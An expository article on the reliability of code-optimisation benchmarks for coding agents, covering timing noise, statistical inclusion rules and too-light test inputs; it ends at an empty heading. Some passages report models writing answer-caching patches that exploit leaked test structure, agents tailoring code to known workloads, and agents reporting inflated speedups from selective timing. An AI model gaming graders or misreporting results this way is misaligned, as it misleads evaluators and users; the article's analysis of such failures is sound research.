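# Whether benchmarks of code speed measure coding agents reliably: timing noise, hardware differences and exploited graders

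## What a speedup benchmark measures and when its score is reliable

A speedup benchmark is a set of programming tasks that require making code run faster without changing what it computes. Most systems now tested on these benchmarks are coding agents, which are language models that use tools to read, edit and run code on their own until they submit a change. A program called the grader builds the changed code, checks its output, times it and returns a score. Developers and researchers increasingly treat these scores as evidence of progress in coding agents. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) raise the question of reliability in *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?* The answer depends on how a timing is converted into a score, which one small task can illustrate.

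### From slow code to a score

Pillow is a Python library for reading and editing images. It can read TIFF files, which may hold several images, called frames. Pillow's `n_frames` property returns the number of frames in a file. In an older version, it counted them by stepping through the file one frame at a time. A Pillow developer later made it faster. *GSO* (Shetty, Jain and colleagues, 2025) uses this speedup as one of the 102 tasks in its benchmark, Global Software Optimization.

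The agent received a build script, a performance test and the repository as it stood before the developer's change. It did not receive an issue, the plain-language report of what is wrong that many coding benchmarks begin with. The test opens TIFF files of one to five frames, reads `n_frames` and a related property in different orders, and records the time. The prompt told the agent to make the test run faster, keep the library functionally equivalent, and not tune the code to the test's particular inputs. The agent had a file editor, a terminal and up to three hours.

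The agent used OpenAI's o4-mini, and its patch relies on the layout of a TIFF file. Each frame has a directory, a list of entries describing the image, followed by the address of the next directory. The patch reads a directory's two-byte entry count, skips the entries, reads the four-byte address that follows, adds one to its frame count, and repeats until there is no further address. It doesn't read the images. According to Shetty and colleagues, the old code decompressed whole frames and its work grew with the square of the number of frames, while the new code's work grows linearly. The developer had added only a simple check.

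The grader then applied the patch, ran the task's tests, checked the results and compared the runtime with that of the developer's version. The patch succeeded, and on the project's website Shetty and colleagues put its speedup at about 4.2×. GSO's main score, Opt@1, is the share of tasks on which one attempt is correct and reaches the developer's speed, so a patch that only just matched that speed would have earned the same credit.

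The Pillow version that the agent started from is the *base code*. The developer's change is the *reference patch*: it ships with the task, shows that a gain is possible and sets the target. The *workload* is whatever the grader times, here the TIFF files and the calls made on them. *Speedup* is the runtime of the base code divided by the runtime of the changed code, so 2× means half the time. *Runtime change* expresses the same comparison as a percentage:

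runtime change = 1 / speedup − 1

A speedup of 1.20× is a runtime change of −16.7%, and 4.2× is −76.2%. A "speedup" of 0.8× is a slowdown, with a runtime change of +25%. Large gains look different on the two scales. Doubling the speedup from 5× to 10× moves the runtime change only from −80% to −90%.

A speedup means little without knowing what the code is compared with, and the website gives no baseline for its 4.2×. That would be a good result over the base code and a remarkable one over the developer's patch. The speedup from a patch also depends on the workload. If the account of how the old code's running time grows is right, the same patch should show a much larger speedup on a medical scan of 500 frames than on test files with at most five.

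### Would the score recur, and what would it show?

Timings of the same code vary between runs and between computers, whereas a patch that passes a correctness test will usually pass it again on another day and another computer. Chen and colleagues list some of the causes: how the operating system divides processor time among programs, what the caches (small, fast memories close to the processor) contain, how heavily other programs are using the main memory, and the design of the processor. A speedup is a ratio of two such timings, and comparing it with the reference patch requires a third timing.

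A small change in measured runtime can turn a success into a failure. GSO counts an attempt as successful if it reaches at least 95% of the speed of the developer's reference patch. Suppose the reference patch takes 1.00 second. An agent's patch that takes 1.04 seconds reaches 96% and succeeds. If the same patch takes 1.06 seconds on the next run, it reaches 94% and fails.

A score is *reliable* to the extent that it would recur if someone timed the same patch again, ran it on another machine, or had the same agent try again. It is *valid* to the extent that it reflects skill at optimisation. A benchmark can have one property without the other.

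While preparing GSO, Shetty and colleagues found that some of their draft tests gave away that the grader would call a function repeatedly with the same arguments. Models responded with patches that stored the first answer and handed it back on every later call. Such a patch would be fast on any machine on any day. Its score would be perfectly reliable and would tell us almost nothing about whether the model can optimise code. (The researchers removed the hints and moved the repetition outside the test script.)

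A benchmark can also miss a real optimisation by a competent developer. When Chen and colleagues re-ran 740 reference patches on four types of machine, only 461 met their own benchmark's entry rule every time. The other 279 may still be real improvements, because a workload can be too weak, or a gain too small, for the benefit to show up every time.

### The benchmarks

The first efficiency benchmarks for language models mostly had them write new programs rather than speed up slow ones, and did not involve agents. *EffiBench* (Huang, Qing and colleagues, 2024) gave models descriptions of 1,000 problems from LeetCode, a website where programmers practise for job interviews. The problems were selected from an initial 2,605 because they involve textbook algorithms such as sorting and binary search, and each was paired with a highly rated human solution from the site's forum. If a model's code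 passes the tests, its score is its runtime divided by that of the human solution. GPT-4's code took 3.12 times as long as the human solutions on average.

*Mercury* (2024) also draws on LeetCode, but it scores a model's solution by its runtime percentile among collected solutions to the same problem. Enamel and EvalPerf reuse short Python exercises from HumanEval and MBPP, two older benchmarks of correctness. Enamel compares the model's solution with one written by an expert. According to *EffiPair* (2026), its score is based on the worst runtimes at several levels of difficulty, and a score above 1 means that the model's solution was faster than the expert's. EvalPerf uses groups of solutions of different speeds, and *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026) notes that it runs them on inputs chosen to require a lot of computation.

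Papers report different sizes for the same benchmarks. Le, Xu and colleagues (2026), who re-timed all four in *Rethinking Code Performance Benchmarks for LLMs*, count 256 tasks in Mercury, 164 in Enamel and 118 in EvalPerf. *DSEffi-Bench* (2026) gives 1,889, 142 and 121. A percentage of "Mercury tasks" can therefore refer to very different totals. In Le and colleagues' paper, the "canonical solution" serves as the base code and the "performant implementation" as the reference patch.

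Unlike a puzzle confined to one function, the Pillow task required the agent to navigate a real library before it could improve anything. Three benchmarks use tasks like this, and all three draw them from optimisations that developers had already made.

To build GSO, Shetty and colleagues used a language model to find performance-related commits in the histories of open-source projects and write tests for them. They kept the commits that made the tests run significantly faster, then reviewed those by hand. The 102 tasks come from ten codebases, but 70 of them are from two numerical libraries, NumPy and pandas. About 60% of the tasks require changes outside Python, in languages such as C.

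*SWE-Perf* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2025) began with 102,241 pull requests, which are changes that a developer proposes to a project. It ran each project's existing unit tests before and after the change and ended with 140 tasks in which at least one test had become stably faster. Using these tests as the workload is convenient, but unit tests are written to catch errors rather than to strain a program, and these took only 0.28 seconds on average before the change. The expert patches produced correspondingly modest gains, cutting runtime by an average of 10.85% on the paper's conservative measure, a speedup of about 1.12×.

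Ma, Hashemi and colleagues (2025) wrote a separate workload script by hand for each of the 498 tasks in *SWE-fficiency* and used the existing unit tests only to check correctness, because projects generally want their unit tests to be quick and keep performance tests separate. They also tried having a language model write the workloads, but its scripts did not consistently show the speedups that developers had claimed. Their task score, the SpeedUp Ratio, divides the agent's speedup by the expert's, so an agent that reaches 1.2× where the expert reached 5× scores 0.24.

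Ma and colleagues report that this ratio varies by less than 0.5% when they repeat the measurement on the same hardware. This is good evidence that the same patches would receive the same scores again on the same machine. It is not enough to support their inference that differences between agents on their leaderboard reflect real gaps in capability. Scores might differ on another machine, or on a second attempt by the same agent, which was not tested because each agent attempted each task once. A patch can also get a stable score without deserving it, as happened with the patches that stored their answers.

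When a benchmark takes its tasks from public code, a model may have seen the developer's solution during training. Shetty and colleagues considered this in 2025 and found the results reassuring, because the best agent then succeeded on fewer than 5% of GSO tasks. That reasoning no longer applies, since an agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 scores 41.18% in the leaderboard data that Chen and colleagues collected up to April 2026. Shetty and colleagues also argued that an agent that beats the developer's patch cannot merely have remembered it. This argument holds up better, but Opt@1 does not distinguish those agents from agents that only match the patch.

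One way around the problem is to build new tasks. *PERFOPT-Bench* (Cui, Ma and colleagues, 2026) uses 12 codebases that work correctly but are slow by design, for instance because of poor compiler settings or a data layout that uses the caches badly. Language models generated the tasks, and human experts made the final selection. The score is the speedup over the base code. It counts only if the code passes hidden correctness tests, and experts inspect suspicious cases.

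A speedup score may also depend on the agent framework, the software that gives a model its tools and runs its loop. On one task, Cui and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 reached 11.1× in OpenCode and 3.0× in Codex. They conclude that credit should go to the agent stack, meaning model and framework together, which seems right as a rule for reporting results. The evidence that the framework caused the difference on this task is weaker, because each figure comes from a single run. The researchers describe their single-run results as snapshots, not stable rankings.

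The remaining benchmarks test kernels, which are small routines that each carry out one heavy computation, such as a step in a neural network. KernelBench has 250 tasks, each built on an operation in PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, and the model must write a faster version for a graphics processor. SOL-ExecBench also tests kernels for graphics processors, but compares them with the best the hardware could achieve. Budanaz, Paleari and colleagues (2026) assembled 722 kernels for *HPCAgent-Bench*, adapting 494 from existing collections, including KernelBench, and adding 228 new ones. The kernels range from short loops that test compilers, through scientific codes for weather and plasma physics, to whole machine-learning models. Some of the existing collections ran on fixed arrays and checked only a checksum, a single number computed from the output, and the team repaired the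 inputs of 201 kernels.

Benchmarks built for agents differ a good deal in what the agent can see while it works, and this affects what a high score can mean.

| Benchmark | Tasks | The agent receives | The grader times |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSO | 102 | Codebase, build script and one performance test | All of the task's performance tests |
| SWE-Perf | 140 | Codebase and the names of target functions | Unit tests that the agent does not see |
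| SWE-fficiency | 498 | Codebase and the workload script | The same workload script |
| PERFOPT-Bench | 12 | Codebase and a written objective | The target metric, with the evaluator hidden |
| HPCAgent-Bench | 722 | A kernel specification and, in most runs, a tool that scores drafts | The kernel on inputs held back until the final grade |

An agent that knows the exact workload can find out where the time goes, as a good engineer would. It can also write code that is fast only on that workload. He et al. withhold their tests because an agent that knew them might strip a function down to the parts the tests exercise.

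### From workload to rank

A benchmark's designers choose a workload. The grader times programs on it and compares the results with the times for the base code, the reference patch or some other target. One rule converts the comparison into a task score, and another combines the task scores into the number that determines an agent's rank on the leaderboard.

Care at one step of a benchmark does not make up for a fault at an earlier step. If the TIFF files are too small for a better algorithm to matter, timing them a thousand times will not reveal an improvement. Sound timings also do not settle how the agents rank. Chen and colleagues looked at eight agents that appear on the leaderboards of both GSO and SWE-fficiency, and found that the two leaderboards rank 9 of the 28 pairs of agents in opposite orders.

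## Why the same program takes different times, and how repeated timing separates a gain from noise

A program's running time depends on the state of the computer as well as on the code. Coignion, Quinton and Rouvoy (2024), in *A Performance Study of LLM-Generated Code on Leetcode*, saw how much this matters when they tested 18 language models on 204 LeetCode problems. Alongside each batch of model-written solutions, they timed the same set of human-written ones. The human code never changed, but its timings did. They varied by about 3.5% on a machine that the researchers had reserved, and by 8.9% on LeetCode's own servers. (These figures are coefficients of variation: the standard deviation divided by the average.)

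Differences between timings of the same program on the same input are *measurement noise*. Noise of 8.9% hardly matters for a speedup of 4×, but it matters a great deal for one of 1.12×, the average for expert patches on SWE-Perf. On one LeetCode problem, the models' solutions fell into four clear groups by speed on the reserved machine, while LeetCode's timings did not separate the groups. Noise may not fully explain this, because the researchers' test inputs may also have been more demanding than LeetCode's.

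### Where the noise comes from

An operating system runs many programs on a few processor cores by giving them short turns. If a background task takes the core during a measurement, the measured time includes the program's wait. The system may then resume the program on a different core, whose caches hold none of its data. Fetching data from main memory can take around a hundred times as long as fetching it from the nearest cache, so a run is also faster if an earlier run has left the data it needs in the cache.

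The processor's speed changes too. Most modern chips raise their clock frequency when they are cool and few cores are busy, and lower it as they heat up. Someone who times the base code on a cool chip and the changed code on a hot one will make the changed code look slower than it is.

Cores also share a limited memory bandwidth, the rate at which data can move to and from main memory. A program that works through large arrays slows down when programs on other cores do the same, even if it has a core to itself. This can be a problem for benchmarks that grade many submissions at once to save time. Ma and colleagues do so on one cloud machine with 64 virtual processors. Each grading process gets four of them, on physical cores that no other grading process may use, and up to 16 GB of memory close to those cores. This stops the processes from interrupting one another. Processes in the same part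 of the machine can still compete for bandwidth, but their scores barely change between repeated runs, which suggests that the competition does little harm.

A physical computer in the cloud usually runs several virtual machines, some of them belonging to other customers, and a benchmark has no control over what the others are doing. Coignion and colleagues avoided this by reserving all 32 cores of a machine and using only one at a time. Even then, the running times of eight of the 204 human solutions had a standard deviation of at least a tenth of their average.

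A less obvious cause is the position of code and data in memory. Two pieces of data that a program uses constantly may happen to need the same slot in a cache, and moving one of them can remove the conflict. Mytkowicz and colleagues (2009) pointed out that these positions can change, even when the source code does not, with the total size of the environment variables (settings that a program receives when it starts) and with link order (the order in which a build tool joins compiled files). In principle, a longer user name could change a timing, because the user name is often stored in an environment variable.

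Repeating a run reduces the effect of random interruptions, but it may not reduce the effect of memory layout. Twenty runs of the same build with the same settings can all benefit from the same lucky layout. A patch also changes where code sits in memory, which can make a program faster or slower for reasons unrelated to the optimisation. To average out this effect, a benchmark would have to vary the layout between runs, for instance by changing the link order and rebuilding.

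All these disturbances affect the timing of short programs more. A half-millisecond interruption adds 50% to a run of one millisecond and 0.005% to a run of ten seconds. *Evaluating Language Models for Efficient Code Generation* (Liu, Xie and colleagues, 2024), the paper that introduced EvalPerf, timed each of its sample solutions five times on a desktop computer with no unnecessary programs running. The shorter runs still varied more, relative to their length. SWE-Perf's brief unit tests are therefore more exposed to timing noise than a workload that runs for a minute.

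### Minimum, median and mean

Most disturbances add time. A program cannot run faster than an undisturbed machine allows, but there is no limit to how long something can hold it up. Timings therefore cluster near a floor, with a tail of slow readings. Here are five invented readings for each of two versions of a program, in milliseconds:

| Version | Readings (ms) | Minimum | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
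| Base code | 102, 104, 105, 107, 131 | 102 | 105 | 109.8 |
| Changed code | 96, 98, 100, 103, 118 | 96 | 100 | 103.0 |

The speedup is 1.06× by the minimum, 1.05× by the median and 1.07× by the mean. If a background task had delayed the slowest base run by another 100 milliseconds, the minimum and the median would not change. The mean of the base code would rise to 129.8 milliseconds, and the speedup by the mean would rise to 1.26×, although neither program had changed.

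The minimum reading comes closest to the time the code would take on an undisturbed machine. However, it leaves out work that the program does only in some runs, such as a periodic clean-up of memory. It also tends to fall as the number of readings grows, so a fair comparison needs the same number for both versions. The median also leaves out the clean-up if it is rare, but it does not drift downward with more readings. Coignion and colleagues used the median to summarise each solution.

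The mean is the right measure for someone who pays for total machine time, because rare slow runs cost money too. But a single interruption can distort it, as in the example, so a benchmark that relies on the mean needs many readings, an otherwise idle machine or some way of removing outliers.

### From repeated runs to a statistical test

The first run of a program often includes work that later runs skip, such as loading libraries, reading files from disk and filling the caches. Many benchmarks therefore start with a warm-up. He et al. run three performance-related unit tests before each measurement. Coignion et al. skipped the warm-up because it made no significant difference in their preliminary tests.

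A warm-up also affects what the benchmark measures. A command-line tool that starts, does one job and exits never gets warm. If the start-up work happens during the warm-up, the benchmark will show little of the gain from a patch that reduces start-up time.

After the warm-up, averaging repeated readings reduces the noise. If single readings vary independently with a standard deviation of 5%, the average of 20 has a standard deviation of about 1.1%. Le and colleagues report that performance engineers commonly recommend at least 30 runs. They criticise older benchmarks for running each program too few times: once in EffiBench and Mercury, and six times in Enamel.

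The order of the runs matters as well as their number. If all the base runs come first, a chip that slows down as it heats up will slow only the changed code. Alternating between the two versions spreads the slowdown over both. As a related precaution, He et al. time the base code again when they grade a patch, even though they already have timings from when they built the benchmark.

They then remove outliers using quartiles. A quarter of the readings fall below the first quartile, a quarter fall above the third, and the distance between the two quartiles is the interquartile range. They drop any reading more than one interquartile range below the first quartile or above the third, whereas the usual textbook rule allows one and a half. In the example, the first and third quartiles of the base code are 104 and 107, so the rule keeps readings between 101 and 110 and removes 131. For the changed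 code, it keeps readings between 93 and 108 and removes 118.

The Mann–Whitney test uses only the order of the readings to assess whether the difference between the two sets could easily have arisen by chance. It compares every base reading with every reading of the changed code and counts how often the base code was slower. The four remaining readings on each side give 16 pairs, and the base code is slower in 15 of them. In the other pair, the base code's reading is 102 and the changed code's is 103.

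If the two versions were equally fast, the four base readings would be equally likely to take any four of the eight places in the combined order. Only two of the 70 possible choices of places make the base code slower in 15 or more pairs. The p-value, the probability of a result at least this lopsided when there is no real difference, is therefore 2/70, or about 0.03.

This kind of test suits timings because it depends only on which readings are slower, not on how much slower they are. Replacing 131 with 231 would not change the result, even without the outlier filter. With all ten original readings, the base code is slower in 20 of 25 pairs and the p-value is 0.075. The filter removed one slow reading from each side, which made the evidence look considerably stronger. Removing those readings is reasonable if background tasks caused them, but misleading if the program did.

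Le and colleagues describe a Mercury task whose supposedly faster reference solution only reorders some conditional statements, leaving the algorithm unchanged. They timed both versions 30 times, and a test for a difference in speed gave a p-value of 0.18. This result alone doesn't prove that the versions are equally fast, but anyone reading the code would expect no difference, and the timings give no good reason to think otherwise.

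A small p-value can mislead too. The test assumes that the readings are independent. If the base runs all happen while the machine is busy and the others while it is quiet, the test will show a highly significant difference between two copies of the same program. With enough runs, even a gain of 0.1% will become significant, so a benchmark also needs to set a minimum gain.

### How three benchmarks decide that a gain is real

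A task can enter GSO, SWE-Perf or SWE-fficiency only if its reference patch satisfies that benchmark's inclusion rule. Chen and colleagues compare the three rules, which are quite different.

GSO requires the reference patch to give correct results and reach a speedup of at least 1.2× over the base code on each selected performance test. For tasks that would otherwise have too few tests, a speedup above 1.1× is enough. Neither threshold depends on how much the timings vary.

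The margin gives less protection when timings are noisier. Suppose that a patch has no effect on speed, each version is timed once, and timings follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5%. The patch will then appear to reach a 1.2× speedup about once in 190 comparisons and a 1.1× speedup about once in 11, so the 1.1× fallback is a much weaker safeguard. Repeating the runs or requiring the gain on several tests makes both errors rarer.

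In the first of its two stages, SWE-Perf ran every unit test three times before and after each developer's change and looked for tests whose runtime fell by more than 30%. This threshold was based on the noise in the timings, which had an average coefficient of variation of about 11%. A 30% drop is roughly 2.7 times that, and the paper cites a rule of thumb that a real signal should be two to three times the noise.

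The tests that passed went on to the full procedure, with a warm-up, 20 repetitions and the outlier filter. He and colleagues then calculate a *minimum gain*, written δ, as follows:

1. Run the Mann–Whitney test on the two sets of readings. If the p-value is 0.1 or more, δ is zero.
2. Reduce every base reading by 1%, which makes the base code look slightly faster than it was, and run the test again.
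3. Repeat with reductions of 2%, 3% and so on, until the p-value is no longer below 0.1.
4. Set δ to the largest reduction at which the changed code was still significantly faster.

A unit test stays in the benchmark only if its δ is above 0.05, meaning that the reference patch still appears faster after the base code's running times are reduced by 5%.

In the worked example, a reduction of 1% leaves the base code slower in 14 of 16 pairs, with a p-value of 0.057, so the procedure continues. A reduction of 2% leaves it slower in only 12 pairs, which raises the p-value to 0.17, and the procedure stops. The minimum gain is therefore 1%, and the test would not enter the benchmark, although the filtered averages differ by 5%. Twenty readings would make the gap between the minimum gain and the difference in averages much smaller. SWE-Perf scores agents with the same calculation, so an agent gets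 credit for the minimum gain rather than the larger difference in averages.

SWE-fficiency requires the reference patch to reduce the base code's mean runtime by more than twice the standard deviation of the patched runtimes. In the example, the reduction is 6.8 milliseconds and twice the standard deviation is 17.5, so this patch fails too. Most of that spread comes from the single reading of 118.

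This rule does not account for the spread of the base code's timings. It also relies on the standard deviation, which describes individual readings, so taking more readings does not shrink it, even though they make the average more precise. The rule sets no minimum gain, so a very small one will pass if the timings are steady enough.

The rules can therefore give different results for the same evidence. The table applies them to two imaginary patches, assuming 20 readings of each version and the same standard deviation before and after the patch.

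| Imaginary patch | GSO | SWE-Perf | SWE-fficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 ms to 97 ms, standard deviation 0.5 ms | Fails: 1.03× | Fails: δ is about 0.02 | Passes: 3 ms is more than 1 ms |
| 100 ms to 80 ms, standard deviation 12 ms | Passes: 1.25× | Passes: δ is about 0.15 | Fails: 20 ms is less than 24 ms |

GSO and SWE-Perf reject a small gain that is almost certainly real. SWE-fficiency rejects a large gain, even though 20 readings would establish it beyond reasonable doubt. These rules aren't necessarily wrong, since there may be good reasons to require large gains or steady timings. But a task that is valid in one benchmark might not have been accepted into another.

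### Why the fastest of many readings misleads

Suppose again that a change to a program has no effect on its speed and that readings have a standard deviation of 5%. Someone times the changed program ten times and keeps the fastest reading. If the readings follow a bell curve, the lowest of ten lies on average 1.54 standard deviations below the mean, so the program appears to take 7.7% less time, a speedup of about 1.08×. The false gain would be about 4% with three readings and about 10% with thirty.

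This is a *selection effect*, because choosing a reading for being low means choosing partly for luck. Real timings can't fall below some minimum, so lucky readings are usually less extreme than a bell curve implies, and the effect is somewhat smaller. It also matters only when the selection favors one version of the code. Comparing the best of ten readings for the base code with the best of ten for the changed code would largely cancel it.

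Coding agents can easily make the lopsided comparison. In their prompt for GSO, Shetty and colleagues instruct the agent to write a script that times the example, edit the code, rebuild it, and run the script again to confirm the improvement. Ma and colleagues note that an agent can run the workload repeatedly and try several alternatives in one attempt. If an agent timed the base code once, tried ten useless edits, timed each once and kept the fastest, it would typically measure an apparent gain of about 8%.

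The agent may then treat the chosen edit as an optimisation and stop looking, or it may build on the edit even if it makes the code slightly slower. When the grader times the patch again, the apparent gain disappears. The benchmark's score is correct in that case, but the agent's reported speedup is not. The agent can correct this by timing the chosen edit and the base code again, alternating between them, and using only the new readings.

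People who build benchmarks face the same problem on a larger scale. The first stage of SWE-Perf runs each unit test three times before a developer's change and three times after. If the change had no effect and the noise followed a bell curve at the average level of 11%, a test would show a drop in runtime of more than 30% about once in 20,000 tries. An average version of xarray, one of the projects in the benchmark, has more than 220,000 test cases, so about eleven would pass this stage by chance for each change that did nothing. SWE-Perf also requires that a test run the changed code, which would remove many of these.

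Their second stage is the right remedy because it uses 20 new readings, and the results suggest it was badly needed. Of the 1,696 candidate tasks left after the first stage, only 140 survived the second, even though it required a minimum gain of just over 5%. The surviving unit tests had all shown a drop of more than 30% at first, but their minimum gains then averaged about 11% per task. The caution built into δ cannot explain such a large fall, since a true drop of 30% should give a δ of roughly 0.27 with noise of 11% and 20 readings. Selection probably explains much of the difference, although He and colleagues also moved from one processor core to five between the stages, which may have contributed.

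Mercury may have a similar problem. Its faster reference solutions are past LeetCode submissions with low recorded runtimes. If many people submit essentially the same program, the copy with the lowest recorded time will look like an improvement on the others. That could be how a reordered set of conditional statements became an example of efficient code.

### Counting instructions or simulating the processor

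EvalPerf avoids timing noise by counting the instructions that the processor executes, using counters built into the chip. Liu and colleagues report that repeated counts differ by at most a few hundred instructions, while most computations in their benchmark can take billions. Le and colleagues criticise EvalPerf, along with the other benchmarks, for repeating each run only five times. This criticism is much weaker for a benchmark that counts instructions, where five repetitions are probably more than enough.

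Liu and colleagues still guard against tasks that are too small. Every solution to a task must execute more than 10,000 instructions, about what it takes to print "hello world". When they sort solutions into groups by speed, they place a boundary between two neighbouring solutions only if the relative difference exceeds

20% + √(10,000 / instructions executed by the slower solution).

The required difference is 30% for a program of a million instructions and just over 20% for a program of a billion. The inclusion rules of GSO, SWE-Perf and SWE-fficiency do not adjust their thresholds for program length in this way.

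Counting instructions leaves out the time the processor spends waiting for data. Suppose two programs add up the numbers in a large table, one reading them in the order they are stored in memory and the other jumping from row to row. They execute almost the same instructions, but the second may take several times as long because the processor keeps waiting for data. An agent that turned the second program into the first could make it several times faster and get almost no credit by instruction count. PERFOPT-Bench includes programs that are slow for this kind of reason.

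Instruction counts also miss gains from parallel work. Dividing a job among eight cores can make it finish much sooner, but the total number of instructions stays the same or rises slightly. Neither problem is likely to matter much for the short Python functions in EvalPerf, where solutions differ mainly in how many steps they take.

PIE, a benchmark in which models optimise C++ programs, measures speed with a simulator, which is software that imitates a processor and calculates how long a program would take on it. The same program and input should give the same simulated time on any computer, no matter what else is running. A simulator can also model caches and the time a processor spends waiting, and it can imitate a chip that the researchers do not own.

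Simulation avoids the timing noise of a real machine, but it has drawbacks. According to Liu and colleagues, it is often much slower than running the program directly, it is hard to set up for languages such as Python, and the calculated time does not necessarily match the time on a real chip.

Shetty and colleagues considered simulators and instruction counters for GSO but rejected both, arguing that neither scales to large codebases. That is plausible for simulators but less convincing for instruction counters, which Liu and colleagues describe as widely available and low in overhead. A better reason for GSO to keep measuring elapsed time is that many of its tasks involve numerical libraries written partly in C, where a good optimisation may work largely by reducing the time the processor spends waiting.

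## Test inputs too light to show a speedup

Precise timing does not help when the inputs are too small for a better algorithm to matter, a common problem with tests written to check correctness. Peng, Wan and colleagues (2025) explain in *COFFE* that such tests aim to cover the corner cases where a program might go wrong, and a few short inputs can do that.

Coignion and colleagues ran into this problem on LeetCode, where the inputs they had at first, such as arrays of two to five elements, were too small to show differences in speed. LeetCode keeps its larger tests private, but it shows users the first test that their program fails. The researchers submitted correct solutions altered to fail on inputs above a certain size, and the site showed them the large inputs they needed.

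### A better algorithm on six numbers

Task 40 in Enamel is to check whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. The base code tries every group of three, so its work grows with the cube of the list's length, O(n³). The expert's solution goes through pairs instead, storing the number that would bring each pair's total to zero and checking whether a later number matches a stored one. Its work grows with the square of the length, O(n²).

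Suppose no three numbers add up to zero, so both programs have to search to the end. Suppose also that a step takes 50 nanoseconds in the base code and 100 in the expert's solution, which has to store and look up numbers.

| Length of list | Base code | Expert's solution | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 steps, 0.0002 ms | 5 steps, 0.0005 ms | 0.4× |
| 6 | 20 steps, 0.001 ms | 14 steps, 0.0014 ms | 0.7× |
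| 100 | 161,700 steps, 8.1 ms | 4,949 steps, 0.5 ms | 16× |
| 1,000 | 166,167,000 steps, 8,308 ms | 499,499 steps, 50 ms | 166× |

On very short lists the better algorithm is slower, because it saves few steps or none and each of its steps takes longer. The longest list in the tests Le and colleagues ran for this task has six numbers.

Fixed overhead hides more of the gain. If the measured time includes 20 milliseconds for starting Python, the speedup on 100 numbers falls from 16× to 1.37×, and the speedup on four numbers is 1× to several decimal places. Benchmarks built from repositories can also fail to show a speedup. When Chen and colleagues re-ran SWE-Perf's reference patches, which are timed on unit tests, they measured gains close to zero.

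### How many reference solutions are measurably faster

Le and colleagues timed the base code and the supposedly faster reference solution 30 times each for 1,538 tasks from EffiBench, Enamel, EvalPerf and Mercury, on a desktop computer with nothing else running. They counted a reference solution as faster if a rank test gave a p-value below 0.05. Only 94 reference solutions (6.11%) met this threshold.

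The size of the differences shows that luck doesn't explain most of the 94 results, even though a test with this threshold would pick out about 77 of the 1,538 tasks by luck if every pair of programs were equally fast. In 92 of the 94 tasks, the reference solution was faster in at least about 74% of all possible pairings of its readings with those of the base code. With 30 readings on each side, luck would produce a result that lopsided in about one of the 1,538 tasks.

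Only two of the significant differences were small or medium, which is odd, because chance should have produced dozens of such differences if most pairs had been equally fast. Many reference solutions were therefore probably slower than the base code on these tests, or did not run properly, since Le and colleagues count a failed or timed-out run as no significant gain. Some may have been slower because a better algorithm can run slower on a tiny input, as in the worked example.

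Others may simply be slow programs. GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote EffiBench's reference solutions, and Huang and colleagues had already found that its code took, on average, more than three times as long as the human base code. Such code is hardly proof that a task can be optimised. The main finding holds without EffiBench, since only 38 of the 538 reference solutions (7%) in the other three benchmarks were significantly faster.

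It is also somewhat unclear which tests Le and colleagues ran for Enamel. *How Efficient is LLM-Generated Code?* (Qiu, Zeng and colleagues, 2024), which introduced Enamel, left out 22 of HumanEval's 164 problems because the work involved does not grow with the input. Le and colleagues' count of 164 tasks apparently includes them. Qiu and colleagues also had an expert write large inputs, with a time limit of twice the expert solution's slowest time. On those inputs, 27 standard solutions from HumanEval+, a version of HumanEval with stricter tests, exceeded the limit.

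If Le and colleagues used the same inputs, it is hard to see why only 11 expert solutions were significantly faster, or why the longest list in task 40 had only six numbers. They may have run HumanEval's original correctness tests instead. In that case, their result is good evidence about those tests but little evidence about Enamel as its designers intended it.

### What the two versions have in common

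To find out why so few gains appeared, two members of Le's team compared the base code and the reference solution in 308 of the 1,444 tasks without a significant gain. The work took about 1,200 person-hours.

They found no meaningful performance change in 99 tasks. In 15 of these, the two programs were identical. In another 80, the reference solution only renamed or rearranged code, as in the Mercury task with reordered conditions. The remaining four replaced hand-written code with an equivalent built-in function. The researchers may have been too strict with those four, because a built-in Python function such as `sum` runs compiled code and is often several times faster than a loop. However, four tasks make little difference to the total.

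The other 209 reference solutions contained a change that could plausibly improve speed. Of these, 183 used a different algorithm and 26 used a more suitable data structure. Two language models sorted the remaining 1,136 tasks and put about three quarters of them in the group with a plausible improvement.

These labels come from reading the code, so they show only that a gain is possible. A different algorithm can also be worse, a particular concern for the 138 of these 209 tasks that come from EffiBench.

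### Generating heavier tests

Le and colleagues then built a system of three agents, powered by either DeepSeek-V3.1 or GPT-4o, to write more demanding tests. The first agent reads the problem and the code, and writes five tests that should make inefficient code run longer. The system runs these tests on the base code. If a test fails, the second agent reads the error log and briefly diagnoses what went wrong and on which line. The third agent then repairs the test, for example by correcting the expected answer or shrinking an input that takes too long.

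The agents get up to three rounds of repairs for each batch of five tests. After two batches, the system runs all ten tests together, makes up to five more passes over any failures, and discards the tests that still fail.

One EffiBench task asks for the length of the longest stretch of text without a repeated character. The longest string in the original tests had 10 characters, while the new tests include strings of a million. The base code moves the start of the stretch forward one character at a time, whereas the reference solution moves it directly to the right place. Both take time proportional to the length of the text, so the reference solution is faster only by a constant factor, but the difference was large enough to measure on a million characters.

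The team re-timed 1,345 tasks, leaving out the 99 that they had found to contain no meaningful change. Significant gains appeared in 323 tasks (24.01%) with DeepSeek's tests and 342 (25.43%) with GPT-4o's. The benchmarks differed a good deal:

| Benchmark | Tasks re-timed | Significant gain, DeepSeek tests | Significant gain, GPT-4o tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| EffiBench | 882 | 159 (18%) | 178 (20%) |
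| Enamel | 138 | 86 (62%) | 82 (59%) |
| EvalPerf | 97 | 37 (38%) | 38 (39%) |
| Mercury | 228 | 41 (18%) | 44 (19%) |

An expert wrote Enamel's reference solutions to be fast, so the benchmark's high figures support the view that real improvements had gone undetected because the inputs were too light.

Le and colleagues compared their system with an earlier one by Peng and colleagues. The earlier system has a model write a short piece of code that builds the test input, because a model cannot reliably write out a list of a million numbers. It also adds checks to the program to reject invalid inputs. It then keeps the five of 20 tests that take the most instructions to run.

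In Le's comparison, these tests showed significant gains in only 27 of the 1,345 tasks with one model and 6 with the other. Chance alone would produce about 67 if no pair differed in speed, so failed runs may explain part of this result. But Peng and colleagues themselves reported only modest gains. For short functions written by Llama 3.1, their tests raised the spread between solutions to the same problem from 19% to 27% of the average instruction count.

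### Why three quarters of the tasks still show no gain

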